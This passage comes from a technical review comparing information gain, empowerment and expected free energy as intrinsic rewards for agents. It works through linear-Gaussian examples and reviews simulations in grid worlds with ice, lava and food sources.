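That is correct for the cart, but it doesn't follow from constant ambiguity, because information gain can still influence the choice through the risk. One of their experiments shows this. Its actions multiply the state instead of adding to it, so they also scale the agent's uncertainty. The agent believes the state is near 1 in each dimension and prefers observations near 3. Doubling the state has exactly the same expected utility as leaving it alone, because it brings the mean closer to the target but spreads out the observations.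 The information gain is 2.58 bits for doubling and 1.58 bits for leaving the state alone, so the epistemic term alone makes the expected free energy of doubling 1 bit lower. Doubling was the best of the four actions they tested.

Control theorists had studied the same issue decades earlier. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, traces it to Feldbaum's idea of *dual control*, in which a controller facing an uncertain process must both steer the process and probe it. Bar-Shalom and Tse later identified systems, of which the cart is one, where probing is pointless because the control can't change how accurately the state is known. If the costs in such a system are quadratic, the best controller can treat its estimate of the state as if it were the true state.

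### Influence under a power limit

If the agent could push arbitrarily hard, it could make any number of pushes distinguishable despite the noise, so its empowerment would be infinite. Modelers usually prevent this by limiting the *power* of the actions, their average squared size, to some value P. The system also needs noise. Salge and colleagues point out that a deterministic simulation has no natural noise level, so the modeler has to choose one.

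The cart's sensor reads S₀ + A + w + v. For someone inferring the push from the reading, everything except A is noise, with a total variance of Σ + V. For a given power, the reading has the highest entropy when A is Gaussian with mean zero, so empowerment over observations is

$$\mathfrak{E} = \tfrac12\log_2\!\Big(1+\frac{P}{\Sigma+V}\Big).$$

With P = 12, a typical push is about 3.5 units. Empowerment is then ½ log₂ 5 = 1.16 bits if the present position has variance 1, and ½ log₂ 7 = 1.40 bits if the agent knows it. These values depend on the chosen power as much as on the cart. Doubling the size of the pushes would raise the first value to 2.04 bits.

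The mean position μ doesn't appear in the formula. A cart at 100 gives the agent as much influence as a cart at zero, so an agent that seeks out high empowerment has nowhere to go. Neither quantity gives the agent a reason to move the cart, but they respond in opposite ways to uncertainty about where it is:

| Present position | State information gain | Empowerment over observations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
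| Uncertain, variance 1 | 0.79 | 1.16 | 1.95 |
| Known | 0.50 | 1.40 | 1.90 |

By the chain rule, each sum should equal the information the reading gives about the new position to someone who doesn't know the push. In the first row, the reading has a total variance of 12 + 2 + 1 = 15, of which 1 is sensor error, so this information is ½ log₂ 15 = 1.95 bits, which matches the sum. In the second row, the total variance is 14, which gives 1.90 bits. With the weather gauge, the agent had to give up some influence to learn as much as possible. Here every push is equally informative, so the agent can use the mixture of pushes that maximizes influence without losing any information.

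Knowing the position increases the agent's influence only modestly. One extra reading before pushing would give the agent half a bit of information about the present position and raise its empowerment from 1.16 to 1.27 bits. Knowing a continuous position exactly would take infinitely many bits, but would raise empowerment by only 0.24 bits in total.

### Dividing power between several actions

Suppose the cart is on a table, with one motor that moves it a full unit per unit of action and a weaker one that moves it half a unit at right angles. The agent now has to decide how to divide its power between them. In general, a singular value decomposition of the matrix from actions to observations, rescaled so that the noise has variance 1 in every direction, splits the problem into independent channels with gains σᵢ. Empowerment is then

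$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{\sum p_i \le P}\;\sum_i \tfrac12\log_2(1+\sigma_i^2p_i), \qquad p_i = \max\!\Big(0,\;\nu-\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}\Big).$$

The solution on the right is called *water-filling*. Each channel is a section of a tank whose floor has height 1/σᵢ², and one pours in P units of water. The water settles at a common level ν, and its depth above each floor is the power that channel receives. A channel whose floor is above the water level receives no power.

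If the cart's position on the table is known, the noise variance is 2 in each direction. The floors are at heights 2 and 8, so the first 6 units of power go to the stronger motor. With 12 units, the water reaches height 11, so the stronger motor gets 9 units and the weaker one gets 3. Empowerment is 1.23 + 0.23 = 1.46 bits, compared with 1.40 bits if the agent divides the power equally.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2024) uses the singular values in this formula instead of their squares, as do Salge and colleagues and *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020). Taken literally, that version would give the motors 6.7 and 5.3 units, which is not the best division.

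The same calculation works for a sequence of actions, with each time step adding its own dimensions. Tiomkin and colleagues collect the effects of all the actions on later states in a *sensitivity matrix*. In a linear system, the effect of an action on the state k steps after it first takes hold is MᵏB, so early actions count for more if M amplifies deviations and for less if it damps them. This matrix connects empowerment to control theory. Multiplying the sensitivity of the final state by its transpose gives the controllability Gramian, which engineers use to find the directions in which a system is easy to push. Over long horizons, the sensitivity is related to Lyapunov exponents, which measure how quickly neighboring trajectories separate. Tiomkin and colleagues define *control Lyapunov exponents*, which measure only the separation that the agent's actions can cause.

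### A motor of unknown strength

Now suppose the agent knows where the cart is but not how strongly its motor works. A push of size a moves the cart by Θa, and the agent's belief about the gain Θ has mean 1 and variance ¼. The predicted variance of the reading now includes a²/4, so

$$I(\Theta;O\,|\,a) = \tfrac12\log_2\!\Big(1+\frac{a^2/4}{W+V}\Big) = \tfrac12\log_2\!\Big(1+\frac{a^2}{8}\Big).$$

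An agent that doesn't push learns nothing about the motor, and a harder push always teaches it more:

| Size of push | Parameter information gain | State information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| 3.46 (power 12) | 0.66 | 1.16 |
| 6 | 1.23 | 1.73 |

State information gain also depends on the push, because a harder push makes the new position less predictable. As with the unlabeled switch, the two columns overlap, and the joint gain equals the state gain. The columns differ by 0.50 bits, which is what the agent would learn about the jolt if it already knew the motor. If we treat Θ as part of the state, the action multiplies a component of the state, as in the multiplicative experiment of Koudahl and colleagues.

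This uncertainty can make an agent leave a target it has already reached. Suppose the agent prefers readings around zero with a variance of 20, and the cart is at zero. An agent that maximized expected utility would leave the cart there, but expected free energy is lowest for a push of 2.83 units in either direction, even though the ambiguity is still constant. The same algebra has two interpretations. In KL control, the agent makes its readings more varied because it prefers a larger variance than it expects, while in terms of epistemic value, it is testing its motor.

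Subjective empowerment has no simple formula here, because each push now adds noise in proportion to its size, but we can bound it. Estimating the push from the reading with the best linear rule shows that it is at least ½ log₂(1 + 12/(3 + 2)) = 0.88 bits. By the averaging inequality from the T-maze, it is at most the average capacity over all possible gains, which is about 1.33 bits. Both bounds are below the 1.40 bits the agent would have if it knew the gain was 1, so the uncertainty that gives it something to learn also reduces its subjective empowerment.

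One push at the power limit, an example of what Feldbaum called probing, lowers the variance of the agent's belief about the gain from 0.25 to 0.10. If the agent then starts again from a known position and its best estimate of the gain is still 1, its guaranteed minimum rises from 0.88 to 1.12 bits.

If the agent has no idea which way the motor turns, so that the mean gain is zero, it can't choose a direction, like the crane operator. It can still choose between a small push and a large one. The large push makes extreme readings more likely, so the agent's subjective empowerment is slightly above zero.

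### Darkness, wind and steep places

The agent had no reason to prefer one place to another because the noise and the dynamics were the same everywhere. Corva changes only the sensor, setting its noise variance to 1 + x² at position x. With the cart's other values, staying at zero gives 0.79 bits of information and moving to 2 gives 0.24 bits, so the agent has a reason to stay where the sensor is less noisy. Corva proves that for a single sensor reading, information gain varies between policies whenever the agent can reach places with different noise. With several readings, moving might make one less noisy and another noisier, so that the agent changes what it learns about but gains the same total information. The proof covers an agent that evaluates the noise at its predicted position, a common approximation, and leaves the exact Bayesian case open.

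To compare this with empowerment, we can consider a rail with several long stretches. Each stretch is linear, so the formulas above apply as long as the agent's pushes keep the cart within one stretch. One stretch is dark, and the sensor error there has variance 5. Another is windy, and the jolts there have variance 5. A third is steep, and the cart rolls away from the zero mark, which doubles the effect of both its starting position and the push, so S = 2(S₀ + A) + w.

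| Stretch | State information gain | Empowerment over observations | Empowerment over states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lit and calm | 0.79 | 1.16 | 1.40 |
| Dark | 0.24 | 0.72 | 1.40 |
| Windy | 1.40 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Steep | 1.29 | 1.58 | 1.70 |

Darkness lowers both information gain and empowerment over observations, but the agent can still move the cart as well as before. Wind lowers empowerment over observations just as much, but it nearly doubles information gain because the jolts give the agent more to find out. Koudahl and colleagues expect an agent that maximizes information gain to avoid wind. This is right if the wind blurs the sensor, but if it moves the agent, as their description suggests, such an agent would prefer the wind.

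The steep stretch raises both quantities because it magnifies the cart's movements relative to the sensor error. But empowerment could never exceed 1.85 bits, however steep the stretch became, because the slope magnifies the push and the agent's uncertainty about the starting position equally.

A pendulum has a steep place of this kind at the top. Gravity pulls the pendulum further away after a small deviation from upright, but pulls it back after a small deviation from hanging. In the one-meter pendulum that Tiomkin and colleagues simulate, half a second after a brief push, the angle has changed 2.3 times as much if the pendulum started upright as if it started hanging. To compute empowerment, they linearize the motion around the path the pendulum would follow without control, then apply water-filling. The agent picks the action that leads to the highest empowerment one small step later.

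The motor was too weak to lift the pendulum directly. Without any reward, the agent swung it back and forth, brought it upright after about 13 seconds and kept it there with very small torques. The method also balanced a pole on a cart and a double pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint. In all these simulations, the agent knew the equations of motion from the start, so the results show the effect of seeking influence without any learning. Tiomkin and colleagues doubt that a rule looking only one step ahead could control anything as complex as a humanoid robot.

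In a nonlinear system, empowerment also depends on the average action, which determines the path along which the agent's influence is measured. In a linear system, adding the same constant to every action shifts the outcomes without making them easier or harder to tell apart. Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, choose the average actions that lead to the highest empowerment, and the agent carries out the first of them before planning again. A simulated hopping robot controlled this way got up after a fall, whereas the usual method, which measures influence around taking no action, failed. The robot settled into a crouch, which gave it more control than standing straight.

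## A grid world with ice and lava: agents rewarded with each quantity

The simulated pendulum swung upright using equations of motion it had from the start. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) instead gave agents a world they had to learn by moving around in it, and rewarded them with information gain, empowerment or a combination of the two. The agents had no other reward while they explored. They also had no preferred observations, so the comparison tests epistemic value alone and not a full active inference agent. The information gain is meant to be about transitions, meaning where an action leads from a given place.

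### The playground and the rewards

The world is a grid of tiles built with MiniGrid, a software library for such environments. The agent starts in the upper right corner and has to leave through a bottleneck of walls and lava. A larger area lies beyond the bottleneck, and the agent can reach it by a shortcut across ice, where the result of a move is partly random, or by a longer, reliable route. Lava is fatal and ends the episode. At each step, the agent can turn left, turn right or go forward.

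The simpler of the two agents is *tabular*. It knows its position and direction, which together form its state s, and it counts how often action a in state s has led to state s′. From these counts N it predicts

$$\hat p(s'|s,a)=\frac{\alpha N(s,a,s')+1}{\sum_{s''}\big[\alpha N(s,a,s'')+1\big]},$$

where α is 100 times the number of states. Before the agent has tried an action, it considers every state an equally likely result. After a single try, it is 99 percent sure that the action will lead to the same place again.

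The information-gain reward is

$$R_{\text{gain}}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'|s,a)\,D_{KL}\big[\hat p(\cdot|s,a,\text{after seeing }s')\,\|\,\hat p(\cdot|s,a)\big].$$

This quantity is built like the parameter information gain, but it averages changes in the agent's predictions instead of its beliefs about the parameters. The empowerment reward is the one-step capacity max I(A;S′|s). The agent computes it from its learned table with the Blahut–Arimoto procedure, so it is subjective empowerment over states. Mantiuk and colleagues also tested a novelty reward, the negative logarithm of a state's share of all past visits, and two combined rewards, the sum and the product of information gain and empowerment.

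### Discoveries and deaths

Over 10,000 steps and five rounds, the information-gain agent discovered the most states. It also died often, because it kept going back to the ice to learn its transitions and slid from there into the lava. The empowerment agent never died, but it stayed in its starting state. The agent rewarded with the sum of the two quantities explored most of the playground, avoided the ice after learning that it was uncontrollable, and had the best ratio of discovered states to deaths. The ratio is undefined for the empowerment agent, which had no deaths.

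The empowerment agent had no reason to leave because it looked only one step ahead. In MiniGrid, an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is, which is a different result from turning left or right. One-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits on every tile of plain floor, even in a corner. A tile in front of lava scores the same, since falling in also differs from turning left or right. Lava is still worse for the agent because a dead agent earns no further reward. Open floor has higher empowerment than the corner only when the agent looks at least three steps ahead. Three moves can lead to 16 different states from open floor and at most 14 from the corner, so empowerment would be 4.00 bits in the open and at most 3.81 in the corner.

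The learned table also discourages the agent from moving. In a state it has never visited, the agent predicts the same spread of outcomes over the whole grid for all three actions, so its estimated empowerment there is zero, as for the operator of the crane with unknown wiring. In a world with 100 states, for example, if the agent has tried each action once in its starting state and each led somewhere different, it estimates 1.57 bits per step there and zero in unvisited states. The table can also overestimate empowerment. Trying just one action once yields an estimate of 0.92 bits, because the spread predicted for the untried actions differs from the one known result.

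Not every agent with such a reward stays put. Massari, Biehl and Meeden (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, compared a curious agent and an empowerment-inspired one with a standard learning algorithm in four grid worlds where external rewards were rare. Both agents seemed to benefit from their intrinsic rewards to a similar extent.

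### How quickly the ice becomes uninteresting

Mantiuk and colleagues say that information gain doesn't account for the fact that experience can't remove the randomness of the ice. This is too strong for the tabular agent, because exact information gain about the parameters fades when the agent knows the noise well. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) prove that, for dynamics with additive Gaussian noise, the information gain from further transitions goes to zero as the agent's beliefs settle on the true dynamics, although the noise remains. They point out that rewards for prediction error have no such guarantee.

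The tabular reward also fades, though it is not exactly I(Θ;S′|a). The counting formula gives the forecasts of a Bayesian who expects most actions to have one reliable result, so the updated prediction is the forecast for a second try of the same action. R_gain is therefore the mutual information between the results of the next two tries. Only the parameters connect these results, so R_gain can't exceed the parameter information gain. For the coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, the first toss gives 0.279 bits about the bias but only 0.082 bits about the second toss.

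We can put numbers on the ice by again assuming 100 states, and by letting an action on ice have two equally likely results that have come up equally often so far. The table gives R_gain in bits:

| Tries so far | Reliable step on plain floor | Step on ice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.50 | 6.50 |
| 2 | 0.019 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.0011 | 0.0070 |
| 100 | 0.00001 | 0.00008 |

After 100 tries, the reward on ice is almost zero, but it is still seven times the reward on plain floor after the same number of tries. An agent with no other reward responds to that difference, however small both rewards are. To keep the two rewards equal, it would have to try each action on ice about two and a half times as often as each action on the floor. An agent that also had preferences would stop seeking out the ice once the epistemic term became small compared with them.

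As the information-gain agent learns more, it also gives up less future reward by falling into the lava. Empowerment doesn't fade with learning, so an agent that receives it at every step always loses reward by dying. When the two rewards are added, an untried action is worth 6.5 bits of information in this example, far more than the 1.585 bits that empowerment can add. After two tries, empowerment is the larger part of the reward on plain floor, which gives the agent a reason to leave the ice. The timing of this change depends on the table's prior and on giving both terms a weight of 1.

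The product would behave differently from the sum in a new state, where all three actions look alike. Empowerment is zero there, so the product is also zero, however much the agent could learn.

### An agent that learns its own states

The other agent uses DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system that learns a model of its world and trains its behavior on runs simulated with that model. The agent isn't given its position. An encoder turns images of its surroundings into discrete internal states, and a predictor forecasts the next state before the agent receives the next image.

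This agent explored the playground with ice and lava for a million steps. The results were similar to those of the tabular agent but less clear-cut. The empowerment agent now explored the whole corner room where it started, but it never got through the bottleneck, while the agents with other rewards did. Combining information gain with empowerment again helped, though less than before.

Mantiuk and colleagues then built four kinds of world, each either deterministic or stochastic and either harmless or harmful. In the stochastic worlds, walls or balls that blocked the path changed position at random. The harmful worlds contained lava or balls that reduced the agent's reward. The agent first explored with intrinsic rewards alone, then had to earn external rewards in new worlds with similar properties but a different layout or different dynamics.

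Novelty and information gain prepared agents best for deterministic worlds, and empowerment did better in stochastic ones. The combined rewards generally did at least as well as their components. During exploration, the novelty agent encountered the least variety, because its internal representation kept changing and made familiar places count as new. The information-gain agent had the most trouble in the stochastic, harmless world. It stayed near the start and watched the walls move, so it saw a great variety of images but rarely reached the goal.

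In deterministic worlds, the empowerment agent settled near the start or far from walls and lava, in what Mantiuk and colleagues call a "comfort zone". In stochastic worlds, it kept moving, which they interpret as an effort to keep its influence. Exact one-step empowerment doesn't explain the preference for open space, since plain floor scores the same beside a wall as in the open. The preference may come from the learned states or from planning around the lava.

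### A different quantity under the same name

The Dreamer agent's information-gain reward is

$$R=D_{KL}\big[p(S'|s,a,o')\,\|\,p(S'|s,a)\big],$$

the divergence between its beliefs about the new internal state after and before it sees the new image o′. Mantiuk and colleagues chose this version because averaging over all possible results would have taken too much computation. But the change is more than a shortcut. The tabular reward measures how much a transition changes the agent's predictions about later transitions, whereas this one measures how much an image changes its beliefs about the present state.

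Averaged over the images that actually occur, the Dreamer reward has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=I(S';O'|s,a)+D_{KL}\big[\bar p(S')\,\|\,p(S'|s,a)\big],$$

where p̄ is the average of the agent's beliefs after seeing the image. The divergence on the right measures how wrong the forecast was, and it shrinks as the agent learns. The mutual information is the state information gain, which stays as long as the world is random.

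Suppose an agent watching the lamp that follows a fair coin first expects it to light nine times in ten. Its average reward is 1.74 bits, of which 0.74 come from the bad forecast. With experience, the reward falls to the 1 bit of state information that the lamp gives on every trial. The moving walls attract an agent in the same way. Mantiuk and colleagues note that, contrary to what theory would suggest, information gain often fails to distinguish what the agent can learn from what is simply random. The theory they have in mind concerns parameter information gain, but an agent rewarded with state information gain should be expected to watch random walls.

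*DREAMer-VXS* (2025) uses the same divergence as a bonus for a robot vehicle and calls it surprise or prediction error, a better name when the forecast is poor. Novelty has a similar weakness. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) describes noisy regions as a reliable source of both novelty and surprise.

Dreamer's training may also add an artefact. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the loss on this divergence has a floor of one nat, or 1.44 bits. When the divergence is below the floor, this loss no longer pushes the encoder and the predictor to agree. A fair coin flip contributes only 1 bit, so a completely predictable transition could keep a reward as large as the coin flip's. If the agents of Mantiuk and colleagues used the same floor, some of their information gain reflected neither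 learning nor randomness in the world.

A better estimate of parameter information gain would compare several learned models. Caron and colleagues use an ensemble of neural networks and subtract the networks' average individual uncertainty from the uncertainty of their pooled forecast. If every network predicts a fair coin, the estimated gain is zero. If half predict heads with certainty and the other half predict tails with certainty, it is 1 bit. In a small regression example with uneven noise, the ensemble's overall uncertainty peaked where the data were noisiest, but the estimated gain stayed low there because the networks had plenty of data.

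The Dreamer agent's empowerment is also a substitute. Finding the best distribution over actions took too much computation, so Mantiuk and colleagues assumed that the agent chooses each of its three actions with probability ⅓. The reward is therefore the action information I(A;S′|s) for those probabilities, not a capacity. On plain floor the two are equal, because equal probabilities are best for three actions with three distinct results. If two of the three actions have the same result, the reward is 0.918 bits instead of 1, as with the three buttons and two chimes. This error is unlikely to explain much of the agent's behavior, and errors in the learned states could matter more.

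Keller and colleagues compared 24 intrinsic rewards, all built into Dreamer, and treated the two separately. One reward is action information without a maximization, and another is the capacity of a learned Gaussian channel, computed by water-filling. They grouped the rewards into families and ranked them by how well the resulting world models supported later tasks. On a scale from 0 for the worst rank to 100 for the best, the top four curiosity rewards averaged 83, while the top four in the family that includes empowerment and skill learning averaged 53.

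We can't judge empowerment as defined from this, because most rewards in that family concern learned skills, and Keller and colleagues suspect that the family does badly with images because it depends on approximate estimates of mutual information. Better estimates of information gain brought only a small advantage over plain prediction error. Disagreement within an ensemble improved adaptation to new tasks by 19.8 percent of a task-trained agent's score, compared with 17.7 percent for prediction error. These averages cover three kinds of setting, two of which simulate a walking body and probably have little noise to mislead a prediction-error agent.

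### An exact case without estimators

Some of the conflict remains even when nothing has to be estimated. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) works out the best behavior for several rewards in a world with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves a display dark, and keeping the display, which shows random colors and responds to button presses with digits. The agent already knows how the display works.

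An agent that maximizes discounted information gain about the alarm always inspects. An agent that maximizes empowerment over the next observation never does, because it has 1 bit of influence every other step with the working display and none with the dark one. An agent rewarded for surprise also keeps the display working, because the random colors never become predictable. It resembles the Dreamer agent watching the walls, and here estimation error can't explain its choice.

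The preference for inspecting depends on discounting. Without discounting, the total information gain is 2 bits for every policy, because an agent that just waits will almost certainly find out, on average over its prior, what the alarm does. Inspecting only provides some of that information sooner.

### Seeking information in order to learn control

An agent can also gain information about the effects of its own actions, which prepares it to control the world. *Learning controllable dynamics through informative exploration* (Loxley and Sommer, 2025) uses the same formula as the tabular reward, with a different prior, to estimate how a system responds to its controls. The paper's smallest example has two states. In state one, control 1 moves the system to state two and control 2 leaves it where it is. Neither control moves the system out of state two. One-step empowerment is 1 bit in state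 one and zero in state two.

An agent that always took the control with the highest immediate gain used control 1 first. It was then stuck in state two, so it could never find out what control 2 does in state one. Over 20 steps, it learned less than an agent choosing at random, which on average stayed in state one a little longer. A planning agent, which also counted the gains it expected later, used control 2 six times before it moved on.

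Loxley and Sommer then embedded these two states in a world of 100 states and tested the learned models on a task. Leaving state one carries a penalty of 2, staying there carries a penalty of 1 per step, and nothing else is penalized. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty for staying forever is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the right decision is to leave. Only the planning agent's model led to this decision. The models learned by the other methods overestimated the probability that control 2 leads out of state one, so the best policy under those models was to keep using it.

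One of the failed methods could jump freely to whichever state and control it expected to give the most information. This had produced the best model in the two-state world, but in the larger one it spread its tries over 98 states that didn't matter for the task. The comparison favors the planner in one respect, because the planner looks ahead by running a simulator with the true transition probabilities it is supposed to be learning. These simulated tries don't count toward its 20 steps.

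The planning agent received no reward for influence, and it entered state two as soon as it had learned enough about state one. An empowerment agent that knew the controls would have stayed out of state two. But it would first have needed to learn what the controls do, and its reward does little to promote that learning. This suggests using the two quantities one after the other.

### Combining the two rewards

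*A unified strategy for implementing curiosity and empowerment driven reinforcement learning* (Magrans de Abril and Kanai, 2018) proposed such a division seven years before the experiments with ice and lava. It describes curiosity as information flowing from the environment to the agent and empowerment as information flowing the other way. A curious agent first explored three connected rooms and trained a model to predict the result of each action. An agent driven by approximate empowerment then used the trained model and moved toward the doors, where it had the most options.

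The curiosity reward is based on the information shared by the next state and the agent's next action, which makes it different from both epistemic terms defined earlier. It approximates this information by the difference between the prediction errors of two models, only one of which is given the next action. The model for the empowerment agent came from a run in which 90 percent of the actions were random. Its average squared error was 0.55, compared with 0.67 for purely random exploration, so curiosity improved the model. As in the Dreamer agent, the empowerment reward used uniformly random actions to measure the range of possible results. It used distances in place of entropies.

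Mantiuk and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had explored combining empowerment with novelty or information gain in a unified reward for the same agent. The 2018 paper doesn't contradict this, because its two rewards drove two different agents, and Magrans de Abril and Kanai left weighting them within one agent to future work. But that paper already contained the idea of combining them, along with a learned model shared by both rewards, and Mantiuk and colleagues don't cite it. *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025) also comes close, but it adds its curiosity bonus to a task reward, not to empowerment. The claim therefore holds against both papers, but only as a claim about a single reward that contains both terms.

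Adding the terms has a weakness that doesn't show up in the playground. The sum rewards the agent for all information about transitions, including information that will never give it any control, and for influence it has long had. One of the rewards that Keller and colleagues tested connects information and influence more closely. It is the agent's current estimate of its empowerment minus the estimate from a slowly updated copy of its model, so it rewards the agent for gains in empowerment.

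With exact estimates, such an agent would get 1 bit for finding out how the unlabeled switch works, and nothing for using it afterwards or for learning the bias of a coin it can't influence. But the reward depends on the agent's beliefs, and Keller and colleagues caution that a rise in estimated capacity doesn't guarantee that the agent controls more than before.

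## Foraging grid worlds: the whole expected free energy against empowerment

The agents on the ice had no preferences, but researchers at Universitat Pompeu Fabra have simulated agents that minimize the whole of expected free energy, including preferences, alongside agents that maximize empowerment. They wanted to promote a third objective, the maximum occupancy principle, which favors variety. In their grid worlds the agent has to eat to stay alive, so food matters under all three objectives.

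### Four rooms in plain view

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024; first posted in 2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, placed an agent in four connected rooms of 25 squares each, with food in one corner of every room. The agent can step to any neighboring square, including diagonally, or stay put. Each step uses one unit of energy, a step on food adds a fixed amount, and the agent can store at most 100 units. At zero it dies and never moves again. The agent knows these rules and sees its position and energy exactly, and its moves are deterministic.

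The occupancy agent maximized the long-run entropy of its own actions, with zero weight on the entropy of states. The empowerment agent calculated the channel capacity between five-step action sequences and its resulting position and energy. It then moved to the neighboring state with the highest capacity, breaking ties at random. The active inference agent planned 200 steps ahead and minimized the divergence between its predicted states and a target distribution that gave food squares slightly higher probability.

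In 50,000 steps, the occupancy agent visited every square in all four rooms, except when meals were small. The empowerment agent moved between the middle of a room, from which it could reach many states, and the food, which it sought when its energy was low. The active inference agent settled on a food square, no matter how weak its preference for food was. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also gave this agent a uniform target. Survival was then its only goal, and it chose at random among actions that served that goal equally well.

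The results were similar when the agents balanced a pole on a cart. The active inference and empowerment agents kept the pole nearly upright, while the occupancy agent let it swing from side to side. In *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared*, Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz (2023) likewise found that the active inference and empowerment agents kept to a few states and actions in a grid world and a cartpole.

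### What remains when the agent sees everything

Kiefer objects that these worlds are a poor test of active inference, which is a theory of agents that have to infer what they can't see. The agent here sees the whole state, so the ambiguity term has no effect on what it chooses.

That is correct, but full observation still leaves the state information gain H(S|a), which is the entropy of the predicted next state. This term was zero in the four rooms because every move had only one possible result. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that minimizing expected free energy then means maximizing log p\*(S), an ordinary reward. This is why the slightest preference for food decided the behavior of the agent, which had nothing to weigh against it.

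One version of the arena did contain randomness, in a noisy room where an agent lands on a neighboring square or stays where it is, with equal probability for each, whatever it tries to do. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues report that a larger positive weight on state entropy drew occupancy agents to this room, but that agents that planned far enough ahead spent less time in it because they couldn't rely on getting food.

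A step from a square in the middle of this room has nine equally likely results, so its state information gain is log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. One-step empowerment is zero, because all actions have the same effects. Suppose an active inference agent prefers a food square k times as much as any other. Standing on food in a calm room then lowers its expected free energy by log₂ k bits per step compared with standing elsewhere there. If k is less than 9, the noise is worth more than the food. If k is 1,000, the food is worth 9.97 bits, and the agent will choose it just as it would with no epistemic term. A strong preference can therefore keep epistemic value from affecting the agent's choices, even where that value isn't zero.

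Kiefer also questions the claim that active inference leads to a single fixed course of action. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove this for their version, in which the best policy is deterministic apart from ties. Kiefer replies that a full treatment would use the generalized free energy, which also rewards policy entropy. As we saw earlier, that objective matches maximum occupancy when preferences are flat. The contrast between these two agents therefore comes from a preference for food and a missing policy-entropy term, not from information gain.

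Kiefer also argues that the occupancy agent, which seems to want to live, avoids death because the simulation represents death as a state with no variety. In a physically realistic model, a dying organism would dissolve into its surroundings, a state of higher entropy, so death should attract an agent that seeks entropy.

### Two food sources and a belief about each

In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Manolis Mylonas and Rubén Moreno-Bote give the agents beliefs in place of direct access to the whole state. The world is a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. The agent can step in four directions or stay. It can store up to 30 units of energy, and a meal adds 15. It still sees its position and energy, but not whether each source currently has food. At every step it gets a yes-or-no reading for each source, which is accurate if the agent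 is standing on that source and otherwise random, with yes and no equally likely.

In the independent condition, a full source stays full with probability 0.8 at each step and an empty one refills with probability 0.2, wherever the agent is. In the depleting condition, the agent's presence can change the probability that a full source stays full, but Mylonas and Moreno-Bote list 0.8 for this probability too, which would make the two conditions identical. They describe the agents' behavior as similar in both conditions.

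Write s for position and energy, h for the hidden food, ω for the two readings and b for the agent's belief about h. Primes mark the next step. The expected free energy of an action is

$$G(s,b,a)=D_{KL}\big[P(s'|s,b,a)\,\|\,p^*(s')\big]+H(\omega'|s',h')+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[G(s',b')\big].$$

The terms are risk, ambiguity and the discounted expected free energy of everything that follows, with γ = 0.99. The preferences p\* are uniform over positions and energy levels, except that zero energy has a probability of one in a million. Empowerment is

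$$\mathfrak{E}(s,b)=\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_5)} I(A_1,\dots,A_5;\,s_5,\omega_5\,|\,s,b),$$

where s₅ and ω₅ are the state and the readings after five steps. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote enumerate all 3,125 open-loop action sequences for each combination of state and belief, which rules out a much longer horizon.

On average over 100 episodes, the active inference agent went to one source and stayed there or nearby. The empowerment agent reached a source and explored a little around it, while the occupancy agent kept traveling between the two sources. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote conclude that empowerment is qualitatively similar to active inference.

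The similarity may be superficial, because the empowerment agent looked five steps ahead and the active inference agent effectively looked about a hundred. The sources are in opposite corners, eight steps apart, so an empowerment agent standing on one can't take the other into account. Position alone wouldn't draw it to a source, because in five steps it can reach all 25 squares from the middle of the grid (4.64 bits) but only 19 from a corner (4.25 bits). The attraction must therefore come mainly from energy. A starving agent can reach few states, and arriving at a square with or without a meal counts as two outcomes.

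How firmly the active inference agent settled depended on an inverse temperature d, which sets how reliably it picks the action with the lowest G:

| | d = 0.5 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average survival in steps | 539 | 4,883 |
| Entropy of the squares visited, in bits | 3.9 | 1.0 |

At d = 10 the agent spent 99.8 percent of its time on a single source. The remaining entropy, about one bit, is what we would expect if half the episodes ended up on each source. At d = 0.8 the agent lived about as long as the occupancy agent, but it made 3.8 trips between the sources per thousand steps, compared with the occupancy agent's 13.3, and stood on a source 41 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent.

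### Information and ambiguity at the food source

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote write that staying near one source has high pragmatic and high epistemic value. The agent's behavior fits both explanations, so we can't tell from it which one is correct. We can separate them by calculating how much information the agent actually gets from a source.

An agent that has just seen whether its food source is full can predict the source's next state with probability 0.8, whether it was full or empty. Staying one more step therefore gives it 0.722 bits of information about the food. After a long absence, its belief that the source is full has drifted to one half, so a visit gives it 1 bit. A step anywhere else gives it no information about the food. The agent doesn't need the reading to learn whether the source is full, because its energy level also reveals whether it has just eaten.

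This information gain is part of the risk term in G. With flat preferences over living states, risk falls as the next state becomes less predictable, and on a source the next energy level depends on whether there is food. Separately, standing on a source lowers the ambiguity term by 1 bit at every step, regardless of what the agent believes, because it replaces one coin-flip reading with an accurate one.

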